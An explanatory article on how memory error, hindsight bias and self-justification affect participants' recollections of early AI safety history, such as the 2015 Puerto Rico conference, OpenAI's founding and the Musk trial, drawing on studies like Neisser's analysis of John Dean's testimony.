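# Memory error and self-justification in recollections of AI safety history

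## Why does the history of AI safety depend so much on people's memories?

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. It took shape around 2000 in writings such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists as a foundational document on designing superhuman AI. For more than a decade afterwards, the field was small enough that most people in it knew one another, and they settled many matters in conversation.

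In the mid-2010s, technology companies, billionaires and large foundations took an interest in AI safety. A few meetings and decisions from those years still matter to the industry, including a conference in Puerto Rico, the founding of OpenAI and a $30 million grant. Outsiders know about them largely from what participants said years later, on podcasts, in blog posts and eventually on the witness stand. Memory researchers have as much to say as historians about whether to rely on such accounts, because people forget, misdate events and tend to remember their own conduct favorably.

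### The events and the people

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2–5 January 2015 | Conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico |
| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI announces its existence, as a non-profit |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, awards OpenAI $30 million |
| 2017 | OpenAI's leaders hold talks about a for-profit OpenAI |
| February 2018 | Elon Musk leaves OpenAI's board |
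| 2024 | Musk sues OpenAI |
| April–May 2026 | Trial in Oakland, California, and verdict |

Ten people recur in this history. OpenAI (2015) announced that its co-chairs were Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Greg Brockman was its chief technology officer and Ilya Sutskever its research director. Altman is now OpenAI's chief executive and Brockman its president. Fortune (2025) reported that Sutskever was among the board members who called for Altman's dismissal in November 2023, and that he left in May 2024 to start his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

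Larry Page co-founded Google. Demis Hassabis co-founded and still heads DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the non-profit that organized the Puerto Rico conference. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research group formerly called the Singularity Institute. Holden Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy in 2017 and joined OpenAI's board as part of the grant.

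Six of the ten were in Puerto Rico together. The caption to the group photograph in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names Musk, Sutskever, Hassabis, Tegmark, Soares and Yudkowsky. According to the caption, Anthony Aguirre, one of the organisers, was behind the camera, and someone pasted him into the picture afterwards.

Several of these people now compete with one another. Musk started the AI company xAI in 2023, and Sutskever's company works on the same problem as OpenAI. Most of them have a stake in how others tell the story, though that doesn't make any of them a bad witness.

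### Recollections, documents and oral histories

A *recollection* is a participant's later account of an event, given from memory. In January 2023, Karnofsky said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* that he thought the OpenAI grant dated from 2016.

A *contemporaneous document* is a record made during an event or within days of it, such as an email, a programme or meeting notes. OpenAI's announcement of 11 December 2015 is one. It lists the founding staff and donors, and records that the donors had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. The announcement is a more reliable source than anyone's memory for who held which title in December 2015.

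Such documents still need care. OpenAI's current copy of the announcement says the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release on FLI's website the same day, and there the phrase ends "as is possible safely". The missing "safely" matters for a history of AI safety. The two copies alone don't show whether OpenAI later trimmed the sentence or the press release and the web page differed from the start. If OpenAI trimmed it, it did so within about fifteen months, because Open Philanthropy was already quoting the shorter wording in March 2017.

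Dates on web pages can mislead too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) is dated 2 January 2015, when people were still arriving in San Juan. But it describes the conference in the past tense and mentions that most speakers have posted their talks, so someone wrote or revised it later. FLI's fuller page is a later compilation, dated October 2015, though the hour-by-hour programme it includes presumably existed in January.

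*Oral history* is the recording of planned interviews with participants as historical sources, and also the study of those interviews. The Oral History Association, a professional body, describes a collaboration in which the interviewer does research beforehand and the interviewee decides what is relevant or appropriate to tell. Where law and ethics allow, the interview can then go into an archive on terms both have agreed to in writing. The University of Edinburgh's *Oral Histories* is an example. In 2024, interviewers for a project on the history of AI at Edinburgh spoke to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and several others. Each interviewee received an information sheet, completed a consent form beforehand and corrected the transcript afterwards.

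Edinburgh's interviews are about AI in general rather than AI safety. So is an archive at Carnegie Mellon University, which has video and transcripts from 22 scholars. One of them, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, sat on the organising committee for the Puerto Rico conference. But Illah Nourbakhsh, who made the archive with Jennifer Keating, said "It's not a history project" and explained that the scholars were talking about the future. Most of what participants have said about the events in the timeline comes from less formal settings, such as podcasts, where guests answer questions without having looked anything up.

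Historians have long argued over how much weight spoken accounts deserve. Ockert (2019), in *How Oral History Opens Up the Past*, reports that some of her colleagues consider interviews less reliable than written documents because they rest on individual memory. She disagrees. While researching her dissertation, she interviewed several television producers and found that the chain of command on one programme had been quite different from what an academic journal article reported. She thinks the error might have gone unchallenged without the interviews. This is only one case, though, and a chain of command that people worked under every day is easier to remember than a remark at a conference dinner.

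### The Chatham House Rule

About 80 people attended the Puerto Rico conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 A Year in Review*. Many were prominent, and journalists would ordinarily have written down what they said, but FLI admitted no media. It made the conference public only afterward, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, an early 2015 post on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many people in AI safety use. The discussions also took place under the Chatham House Rule.

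The Chatham House Rule is named after the London policy institute where it originated. Chatham House states that participants "are free to use the information received", but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. So an attendee may write that someone at the meeting expected human-level AI within twenty years, but not who it was or that the person was from Google. Any group can adopt the Rule for its own event, and a group that finds it too loose can hold the event "off the record" instead.

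The Rule also covers attendance. According to its official questions and answers, reproduced in the Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule* (2024), a list of participants should not circulate beyond the participants themselves.

FLI used the name "Chatham House Rule" but wrote its own terms: "nobody's talks or statements will be shared without their permission". This is stricter than the official rule, which lets people repeat what they heard as long as they don't name anyone. FLI was less strict about identities, and published a list of participants, a captioned photograph and the names of the speakers. Historians therefore know a good deal about who was in San Juan and what the sessions were about, and many of the slides are online. They know much less about the conversations, and participants' accounts later diverge over these and what came of them.

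How people treat the Rule affects which recollections exist. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who had been to several events held under it, complained in *On the Chatham House Rule* that keeping attendance secret is hard, and that a significant number of people he asked at such events did not know the Rule required it. He admitted breaking the Rule several times, once by forwarding a logistics email to his wife with the other recipients' addresses visible. A commenter added that workshops held by FLI and by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, had used the Rule, so Puerto Rico was not unusual in this field.

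Another commenter observed that if the careful attendees keep quiet, the only people who openly discuss the specifics of a meeting are those who don't take the Rule very seriously. This is one person's impression from several events, but the logic is hard to fault. The recollections that reach the public are then skewed towards those people's accounts, regardless of how well they remember the meeting.

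### Dinners, calls and a lawsuit

Formal secrecy explains only part of the gap. OpenAI's founders discussed the idea at dinners and on calls in 2015, before there was an organisation to keep minutes. Funders also worked largely through conversations. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) page is more candid than most funders' announcements, with a page-long case for the grant and a list of questions for judging it later. But it covers the decision process in two sentences: OpenAI first asked about funding for safety research, Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this grant, and its staff then visited OpenAI's office and talked with OpenAI's leaders, other organisations and technical advisers. The staff wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult to communicate our full thinking" on why the grant was so much larger than others in the field. The person who had investigated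 the grant reviewed the page but did not write it, and OpenAI's staff saw it before publication.

On the same page, Open Philanthropy discloses that two OpenAI researchers who advised it, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It deserves credit for disclosing this. But housemates have little reason to write to each other, so whatever they said about OpenAI at home survives only in their memories, if at all.

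Years later, people may also feel unable to speak. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter on Karnofsky's time as a director starts by saying they are unsure what can be shared publicly "for legal reasons". The discussion also describes Altman's attitude during the grant negotiations as closer to a friendly invitation than a plea for money. Tone like that is seldom recorded in writing, so memory is usually the only source for it.

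The main exception to this shortage of documents is OpenAI's dispute with Musk. Emails, messages and private notes from OpenAI's first years became public mainly because he sued. Both sides in a lawsuit have to hand over documents, and each side's lawyers then show the court the ones that help their client. As a result, the public record is detailed on what the founders told each other about profit and control, but thin on nearly everything else. The Puerto Rico conference, for example, has not led to a lawsuit, and any private notes its participants took have mostly stayed private.

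The trial also produced new recollections, some of events more than ten years old, from people with a great deal at stake. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, and Brockman disclosed in court that his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. Altman and OpenAI replied that nobody had ever promised to keep it a non-profit for good, and that Musk knew this. Documents could hardly settle some of the testimony, such as Altman's statement that he had felt Musk "had abandoned us". The verdict form in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) shows that the jury found Musk had sued too late and did not rule on his allegations, so it did not choose between the two accounts.

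### Three ways an account can be wrong

A false recollection may be an honest error, in which the speaker's memory has failed in no particular direction. It may be an unknowing revision, in which the memory has shifted to make the speaker look wiser or more consistent, and the speaker sincerely believes it. Or it may be a deliberate lie. All three can produce exactly the same sentence. An old email may prove the sentence wrong, but it dates from the event and not from the interview, so by itself it cannot show what the speaker believed while talking, and therefore whether the speaker was lying or mistaken.

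Karnofsky's date for the grant is a mild example. He placed it in 2016, but Open Philanthropy's own page gives March 2017. Honest error looks like by far the most likely explanation, because he was speaking about six years later, marked the date as a guess, and had no obvious reason to prefer the earlier year. That is an inference from the circumstances, since the dates would differ by just as much if he had had a motive. He may not even have been wrong, because he may have been thinking of the discussions before the award. Open Philanthropy's page does not date them, and they could have begun in 2016. The podcast's description of the episode also gives 2016, but its writer may have taken the year from the conversation, in which case it adds no support.

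Some mismatches involve no error. An attendee's entry on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), a research centre at Oxford, dates the Puerto Rico conference to 3–5 January, while FLI gives 2–5 January. The programme for the 2nd lists only registration and an evening reception, and the talks began the next morning, so both dates are right, depending on whether the first evening counts as part of the conference.

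The error may also be in the document. The LessWrong post about the conference slides named the writer Sam Harris as an attendee, but a reader reported that he was not on the participant list the post linked to. FLI's photograph caption lists him as seated at the front. If Harris had mentioned the trip in an interview years later, anyone who checked only the participant list would have concluded that he misremembered.

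## How accurate is memory of an event ten years later?

Anyone who describes the Puerto Rico conference today is looking back almost twelve years. Studies of memory for real events after long delays seem to conflict. In a ten-year study of memories of the 11 September 2001 attacks, about 40% of people's answers about how they heard the news no longer matched what they had first reported. In a study of two ordinary events, with delays of up to a few years, more than 90% of the details people recalled were correct.

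### Bartlett's ghost story

Psychologists now describe memory as *reconstructive*, meaning that people rebuild a past event from fragments and general knowledge each time they recall it. This idea owes much to the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In experiments he published in 1932, people read a supernatural folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and then reproduced it from memory several times at increasing delays. Their versions grew less accurate, and they replaced some of the stranger parts with things that made more sense to them.

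Bartlett's result was famous for decades before anyone replicated it. Several attempts failed, and the researchers suspected that it couldn't be replicated. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure closely. They tested their subjects after 15 minutes and a week, then tested everyone they could still reach after six months. The subjects forgot more of the story as time passed, and distortions made up a growing share of what they wrote. After long delays, they also added statements that weren't in the story.

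*Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) argues that neither Bartlett's experiments nor his theory show remembering to be inherently unreliable, and points out that he gave examples of impressively detailed and accurate recall. The story he used was also odd, and people tend to change odd material so that it makes sense to them. A researcher recalling a workshop in their own field has less reason to do this. But someone who has been to twenty such workshops knows how they usually go, and can unknowingly fill a gap in memory with what usually happens.

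### John Dean and the White House tapes

Historians can seldom check someone's memory of a private conversation against a recording, but the Watergate scandal allowed them to. In June 1972, burglars working for President Richard Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the offices of the Democratic National Committee, and White House officials then tried to hide their own involvement. John Dean, Nixon's counsel, was at the centre of the cover-up. A year later he described dozens of meetings to a Senate committee in a 245-page statement, which he had prepared without notes or a diary. Some writers were impressed enough to call him "the human tape recorder". Soon afterwards, the committee discovered that conversations in Nixon's office had been recorded.

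Neisser (1981), in *John Dean's Memory*, compared Dean's testimony about two meetings with the transcripts. One took place on 15 September 1972, when a grand jury had just indicted seven men, none of them senior. Dean testified that Nixon asked him to sit down, told him he had done a good job and was pleased that the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the seven. Dean also said he had declined the credit and warned that the cover-up might one day unravel. According to the transcript, Nixon said none of those things at the start of the meeting. Dean gave no such warning and instead predicted that "nothing is going to come crashing down to our surprise". Nixon did praise him later in the meeting, for putting his fingers in the leaks, but Dean didn't mention that.

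Neisser thought Dean was describing the meeting as it should have gone. He didn't think Dean was simply lying, because the real conversation was just as incriminating for Nixon as the one Dean described. He was less sure of this for the invented warning, which he called a serious and perhaps deliberate misrepresentation.

Dean did much better on the meeting of 21 March 1973. He had asked for it so that he could tell Nixon how bad things had become, and he did most of the talking for the first hour. His testimony about that hour was largely right. Neisser thinks this was because Dean was remembering a report he had prepared beforehand and had probably gone over many times since. Even so, his testimony improved on what he had told Nixon, which was that there was a cancer close to the presidency. He added a warning, absent from the transcript, that it would kill the president. Haldeman, the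 chief of staff, then joined them for another 45 minutes, and Dean forgot almost all of that part.

In both cases Dean remembered a larger role for himself than he had played. He remembered being praised at the moment he had wanted praise, and he remembered foresight he had not shown. He forgot the part of the March meeting when he was no longer alone with the president. The remembered foresight may be partly due to hindsight bias, the tendency to remember one's earlier expectations as closer to the known outcome than they were.

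Yet Dean was right about what mattered to the committee. There was a cover-up, Nixon knew about it, and he was willing to pay the burglars to keep quiet. Psychologists call the general meaning of an event its *gist*, as opposed to the exact words, dates and sequence. Dean's case suggests that gist has more than one level. He failed to give even the gist of what people said at the start of the September meeting, but he had absorbed the gist of the whole situation from many conversations. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for memories like this, in which one vivid scene stands in for a series of similar events. If a founder of OpenAI describes a dinner at which everybody was worried about Google, the worry may well have been real even if no single dinner went that way.

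Dean is a single case, and Neisser guessed that he reconstructed more than most people would, because he was ambitious and the stakes were enormous. Dean testified only nine months after the September meeting. Participants in AI safety's early history have had far longer to forget, and some of them have also had a lot at stake.

### Ten years after 11 September

Hardly any study has followed the same people's memories of one event for as long as ten years. In the best known, *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack*, Hirst, Phelps and colleagues (2015) surveyed people in several American cities between 17 and 21 September 2001, and again after 11, 35 and 119 months. Of the 2,117 who returned the first survey, 202 completed all four.

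The surveys covered two kinds of memory. Six questions were about *flashbulb memories*, the psychologists' term for memories of how people heard the news. They covered the source of the news, where people were, what they were doing, what they had been doing just before, how they felt, and whom they first communicated with. The researchers had no recording to check these answers against, so they scored whether each later answer matched the one from the first week. Other questions were about the attack itself, such as how many planes were involved, and their answers could be checked against the facts.

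| Time after the attack | Answers about hearing the news that matched the first survey | Accuracy on facts about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | (baseline) | 91% |
| 11 months | 63% | 80% |
| 35 months | about 56% | 81% |
| 119 months | about 60% | 81% |

Most of the decline in accuracy happened in the first year, and people's accounts changed little after that. This is mildly encouraging for anyone interviewing witnesses about 2015, because an account from 2026 may not be much worse than one from 2017 would have been. But errors also tended to persist. When someone's answer had changed by the second survey, they were more likely to repeat the new version in the third than to go back to the original. A person who tells the same story in two interviews years apart may therefore have been wrong both times.

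Confidence did not help identify the errors. Ten years later, nearly everyone still answered at least five of the six questions about hearing the news, and average confidence was above 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. But more confident people were not noticeably more consistent (the correlation was 0.07).

People remembered some facts about the attack better than others. After ten years, 88% still knew the number of planes, down from 95%, but the score for naming the two airlines had dropped from 88% to 56%. Accuracy about where President George W. Bush had been during the attack fell from 90% to 60% in the first year and then recovered to 85%. Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, which has a long shot of Bush in a classroom, had come out in the meantime. People may therefore be right about a public fact because they have seen it again since, so their accuracy about public facts doesn't show that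 their private memories are equally good.

These figures have limits. Hirst and colleagues report consistency rather than accuracy for the flashbulb memories because a first report can be wrong. The sample was not representative of Americans, and those who stayed in the study were somewhat more likely to have suffered a loss or inconvenience in the attack. Hearing news also differs from taking part in a meeting, where a person speaks, makes decisions and may have prepared beforehand.

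### The evidence for high accuracy

In *The Truth Is Out There*, Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020) tested people's memory of two events they could verify. One was a 30-minute audio-guided tour of art at Baycrest, a hospital and research centre in Toronto, which people described two days later. The other was a scripted procedure for fitting a respiratory mask, which Baycrest employees had gone through as part of their jobs. The longest delay before recall was two years according to Diamond's summary in TheScienceBreaker, *How accurate is our memory?*, or three according to Baycrest. There were 74 participants, according to Neuroskeptic's *The Surprising Accuracy of Memory* (2020). The researchers asked them to say everything they could remember, then checked each detail.

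Between 93% and 95% of the details participants recalled were correct, and accuracy didn't fall with age or delay. Memory scientists and other academics who read a description of the study had predicted that more than half would be wrong. About three-quarters of the participants made at least one error, but they made few. They forgot most of the experience, recalling about 25% of it at best, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

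Diamond is cautious about generalizing from this result because nobody had misled the participants or asked them leading questions, and there were no very similar events to confuse with the tour or the mask fitting. The fitting is also unlikely to have affected anyone's reputation. Since no delay came near ten years, the study can't show that accuracy stays above 90% for that long.

### Why the two results are compatible

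Memory errors include errors of *omission*, where people leave something out, and errors of *commission*, where they state something false. Diamond and colleagues calculated accuracy only from the details people offered, so omissions didn't lower the accuracy score. The surveys about 11 September asked everyone the same six questions, and nearly everyone answered nearly all of them.

Questioning alone can change how accurate a person's recollections are. Suppose a meeting had 100 details, and a participant talking freely recalls 20, of which 19 are right. That is 95% accuracy, although 80 details are missing. An interviewer then asks about ten of the missing details, and the participant, wanting to be helpful, answers all ten and gets five right. Accuracy falls to 24 out of 30, or 80%.

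When Senator Baker pressed Dean for Nixon's exact words, Dean first admitted that he couldn't recall whether Nixon had said one of them. Under more pressure, he began to vouch for exact language and insisted that he had told Nixon the matter had been "contained", a word that appears nowhere in the transcript. *Supporting Witnesses and Victims to Invoke Episodic Retrieval Mode* (2026) reported an experiment in which people recalled more correct details and made fewer errors when they came up with their own memory cues than when an interviewer supplied them.

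The events also differed in how easily people could confuse them with similar ones. On 11 September people heard the news, moved around and talked to one person after another, and Dean had met Nixon and Haldeman repeatedly about the same problem. An art tour is easier to distinguish from other experiences. By this reasoning, the Puerto Rico conference should be easier to remember accurately than the OpenAI founders' many conversations in 2015, at least for people who didn't go to several similar conferences. No study has tested that comparison directly.

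Psychologists still disagree about how reliable memory is in general. Blank and Oeberst (2025), in *Exploring common ground in the repressed versus false memories debate*, write that the "memory wars", a long argument about delayed memories of sexual abuse, are not over. One current dispute is about the "lost in the mall" experiment, in which researchers try to persuade adults that they once got lost in a shopping centre as children. A 2023 repetition with 123 people reported that 35% came to believe or remember the story. The psychologists Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin reanalysed the data and found that none of those people had reported an entirely false memory. According to Royal Holloway, University of London, half of them had actually been lost at some point and were probably describing that, with the time or place changed.

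Andrews and Brewin put the true rate of false memories at 4%. *Still Lost in the Mall*, a reply, rejects their conclusions on the grounds that memory is reconstructive. The dispute matters less for the history of AI safety than for the courts, because hardly anyone suspects that a participant falsely remembers an entire event, such as the Puerto Rico conference. Participants are much more likely to attach a true memory to the wrong occasion, an error that was common by Andrews and Brewin's count.

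Other recent reviews fall between the two camps. Fivush and Grysman (2026) describe autobiographical memory as both accurate and prone to error, because people combine specific details with inferences, similar experiences and things they learned afterwards. Mickes, Wilson and Wixted (2025), in *The cognitive science of eyewitness memory*, compare a witness's memory to forensic evidence. It can be good evidence, but other people's questions and information can contaminate it, so they advise police investigators to rely on the first test, before that has happened. For a historian, the equivalent would be a letter or blog post written soon after the event, which should count for more than the same person's sworn testimony in 2026, after years of news coverage and conversations with lawyers.

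### Wrong dates and wrong sources

*Misdating* means remembering an event correctly but placing it at the wrong time. Dean's testimony contains a clear case. On 21 March 1973 Nixon said several times that he could get a million dollars for the burglars. Dean said he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman to say it, but he placed the remark on 13 March, and the transcript of that day's meeting doesn't contain it. He had worked out his dates by going through newspaper clippings and asking himself what he had been doing when each story appeared.

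An experiment supports this. In a companion to the study of the art tour, Diamond and Levine compared the order in which people remembered events with the true order. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that older adults were less likely than younger ones to remember the order correctly, even though the details they recalled remained accurate. Someone can therefore describe two conversations well and still reverse their order. The order of events matters in several disputes about the founding of OpenAI, including when Musk and Larry Page quarrelled over AI, because the quarrel can only have led to events that came after it.

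*Source confusion* means remembering a fact or idea but not where it came from. Within a week of the attack, one person in the 11 September study wrote that they had learned of it from the *Today Show*, a television programme. A year later they wrote that a girl in their dormitory had rushed in and told them, and they repeated this three and ten years after the attack. The girl may have come in at some other time that day.

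People also name sources for things they cannot have heard. For *False memory and COVID-19*, researchers showed participants real news stories mixed with two invented ones, and 55% said they remembered at least one of the fakes. Asked where they had come across the fake stories, 46% named the internet, 18% television and 10% family or friends, while only 14% couldn't say. Some may have been thinking of similar stories that really circulated, but the sources they gave were still wrong. Similarly, someone who is sure they heard about the plan for OpenAI from Altman at a dinner may have read about it afterwards.

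### Which parts of a recollection to trust

Recollections are most trustworthy about who was involved, what they were trying to do and what worried them. Dean remembered these things correctly but got individual conversations badly wrong. His errors suggest that recollections are less trustworthy about the speaker's own importance, which is easy to exaggerate in later accounts because the speaker is often the only witness to it.

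People also usually remember correctly whether they attended an event, at least if it was a meeting that lasted several days. Their memory becomes doubtful when having been there brings prestige. In 1825, fifty years after the Battle of Bunker Hill in the American Revolution, organisers of a monument collected statements from 40 old soldiers who had fought there or said they had. According to American Heritage's *Memory as History* (2024), a historian who later examined the statements concluded that some of the men could not have been anywhere near the battle. After decades of telling the story, they no longer distinguished what they had done from what they had read or heard. For the Puerto Rico meeting, FLI's photograph settles most questions about who was there.

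Memories of exact words are much less trustworthy, though people do remember some. *Flashbulb Memories in the Communication of the Diagnosis of Visual Impairment* describes interviews with mothers about how doctors had told them of their child's condition. Ten years after a first interview, 53.3% of the mothers repeated their account in the same words, and nearly all the others kept the meaning but changed the words. But few sentences matter as much to a listener as their own child's diagnosis, and the mothers may have been remembering their earlier descriptions. A quotation from a dinner in 2015 is best read as a paraphrase unless someone wrote it down. It may also be attributed to the wrong speaker. Dean remembered Nixon citing J. Edgar Hoover, the former head of the FBI, but Dean himself had brought Hoover up.

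People's memories of how they felt are relatively unreliable, however sincerely they describe them. In an earlier report on the 11 September surveys, Hirst, Meksin and colleagues found that people remembered their emotional reactions less well than where they had been or who had told them the news.

Remembered dates are weak evidence unless the speaker can tie them to an event with a known date, and Dean's clippings show that even this can fail. Remembered order is more reliable when one event had to come before another. Ten years after 11 September, people scored 89% on the order of that day's events, but anyone could work out that a plane hit each tower before it collapsed. When either order would make sense, as with two phone calls in the same month, a document is far better evidence than memory.

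People seem to remember numbers that were the point of the story. Dean remembered the right sum even though he had the wrong day, and most people still knew how many planes there were. But both figures came up repeatedly, and these studies didn't test a number mentioned once over dinner. There's no obvious reason why people would remember that number better than the words around it.

A claim that something never happened or never came up may be the least reliable kind of recollection, because people forget most of what they experience and may have been absent when the event occurred. *Memory as History* reports that one party insider, when asked how the Republicans had chosen their vice-presidential candidate in 1940, said nobody had ever mentioned Senator Robert Taft for the job. But an aide to Taft remembered that Senator Warren Austin of Vermont had come to the door leading a small group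 and asked him to find out whether Taft would accept. The aide brought back an immediate no.

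## Why do people misremember what they themselves believed and intended?

Interviewers usually want to know what participants thought at the time as well as what happened. A photograph can show that Musk was in San Juan in January 2015, but not what he expected from AI or what he hoped to achieve by funding OpenAI. The speaker's memory is often the only source on such questions, and it is compromised because the speaker now knows how things turned out, may hold different opinions and may have a reputation to protect.

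### Remembering a prediction once the outcome is known

Hindsight bias may partly explain why John Dean remembered foresight he had not shown. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested for this bias in *I Knew It Would Happen*, using President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. They asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip. These included Nixon meeting the Chinese leader, Mao Zedong, at least once, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing to a joint space programme.

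Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to write down their original probabilities again. They told students who had forgotten a figure to give the one they would have chosen on the eve of the trip. The students then marked which outcomes they thought had happened.

About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The line Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the median answers implies that a student who had given an event a 20% chance would later remember giving it about 61%. This estimate is rough because some of the medians were based on five or fewer answers. For events the students believed had not happened, the bias was too weak to distinguish from chance.

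By the students' own account, 10% of the events they had given no chance of happening did happen. But very few of the events they remembered rating below 30% had happened, so they remembered fewer surprises than there had been. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that such people would learn little from their mistakes, because they did not remember making them.

Some students had missed the first questionnaire and could only reconstruct what they would have predicted. They showed much the same bias as those who had written their predictions down. So publishing a forecast in 2015 may not help its author remember it more accurately, though it lets other people look it up.

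Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people start from what they now know, try to estimate how likely the event would have seemed without that knowledge, and don't adjust enough. This can happen even when people don't want a flattering answer.

Blank et al. treat this distortion of memory as one of several forms of hindsight bias. Another is coming to see an outcome as inevitable. A person's old emails might refute "I always expected OpenAI to become a business," which is a claim about their own past, but they can't refute "OpenAI was bound to become a business," which is an opinion about OpenAI.

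Hindsight bias is among the best-supported findings in this area. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault et al., 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a modest average effect. But retellings of the Nixon study have become neater than the study itself. Bernstein et al. (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, write that participants who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely later recalled thinking it likely. That would fit the general pattern, but the 1974 report gives no separate results for that meeting.

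### Remembering an opinion after changing it

*Consistency bias* is the tendency to remember one's earlier opinions as closer to one's present opinions than they were. Markus (1986), in *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes*, used surveys in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1973 and 1982, and in 1982 also tried to recall their 1973 answers. Their recollections were more closely related to their 1982 opinions than to their actual 1973 answers.

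Ross (1989) proposed in *Relation of Implicit Theories to the Construction of Personal Histories* that people who can't recall an old opinion start with their current one and ask themselves whether they are likely to have changed. On politics, most people assume they haven't.

When people expect to have changed, the same reasoning leads them to exaggerate the change. In an earlier experiment by Ross and Michael Conway, students took a study-skills course that barely helped them. Afterwards they remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. An AI researcher who says "I used to be completely naive about this" may therefore be wrong, just like one who says "I've been warning about this for twenty years". An interviewer may be less inclined to check the admission of naivety because it sounds more candid.

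### Remembering one's share of joint work

People also tend to overstate their part in things they did with others. Ross and Sicoly (1979), in *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution*, asked husbands and wives separately how responsible they were for each of twenty activities. For most activities, the two estimates added up to more than 100%. This held even for unflattering activities such as causing arguments, so vanity can't fully explain it. Ross and Sicoly thought that people recall their own contributions more easily than anyone else's.

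People overclaim credit more in larger groups, according to Schroeder, Caruso and Epley (2016) in *Many Hands Make Overlooked Work*. If three founders each claim half the credit for an organisation, their claims add up to 150%, so at least one of them must be wrong. All three may still be sincere, and the same may be true of OpenAI's founders when they make rival claims to credit.

### Remembering one's conduct as better than it was

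*Self-justification* means changing an account of one's past conduct, knowingly or not, so that the conduct looks reasonable or right. The usual explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort that the psychologist Leon Festinger thought people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. Since they can't undo the action, they change the belief to ease the discomfort.

In a classic test of the theory, people write an essay arguing against their own opinion. The experimenter tells some that they can refuse and gives the others no choice. In theory, people who believe they chose freely have more to justify, so their opinions should shift further towards the essay's position.

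Vaidis and colleagues repeated this test with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). They found no significant difference between people who had a free choice and people who didn't. Both groups' opinions differed from those of people who had written about something neutral, so writing the essay had some effect, but apparently not for the reason the theory gives. The experiment also measured current opinions rather than memories. Cognitive dissonance is therefore a weak basis for claiming that a particular person has altered their memories of the past.

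*Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues, 2020) reports more direct evidence about memory, from five experiments with 3,190 people. Each person decided five times how to split money with an anonymous partner, and later took a surprise test on how much they had given on average, with a bonus for accuracy. In four of the experiments, people also said how much they thought it would be fair to give.

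People who had given less than they considered fair tended to remember giving more than they had, while those who had met their own standard did not, even if they had given little. People who had given more than their standard did not remember giving less than they had, as they would have if people had simply forgotten and guessed that they did what they thought was fair.

In the last experiment, Carlson and colleagues had a new group repeat the exact choices of an earlier group, and told the new group that they were not responsible for those choices. The bias disappeared. Both groups had the same amounts to remember, so this is good evidence that the original errors were motivated.

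The effect is far from universal, since only 64 of the 143 people who fell short of their own standard in the third experiment made any memory error. The delays were short, one team ran all the experiments, and some people may have given up part of their bonus to look better to the researchers. The evidence for motivated misremembering is therefore respectable but much thinner than the evidence for hindsight bias.

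The people who misremembered were those who had broken their *own* standards. If the result carries over to larger decisions, a founder or funder who thought a decision was entirely proper would not have this motive to misremember it, however bad the decision looks to a critic. Historians therefore couldn't tell from the decision alone how strong the motive was.

### What did MIRI expect?

Most people's early beliefs about AI are hard to check because they didn't write them down. MIRI's writers wrote down many of theirs, but people have been arguing about what they meant since at least 2023.

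In October of that year, Matthew Barnett posted *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* on LessWrong. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, generally did what its users meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. Barnett thought this should make Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger more optimistic about *alignment*, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people want.

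Barnett claimed that MIRI's writers had expected it to be hard to *specify* human values, meaning to produce an explicit function that rates any outcome about as well as an ordinary person would. In a note at the top of his post, he rejected the reading that they had expected AI not to understand human values. An AI could understand human values without providing such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. But anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer.

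Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied that the main difficulty had always been making AI *care* about human values. MIRI's research agenda had illustrated this with the example of people who use contraceptives even though they understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

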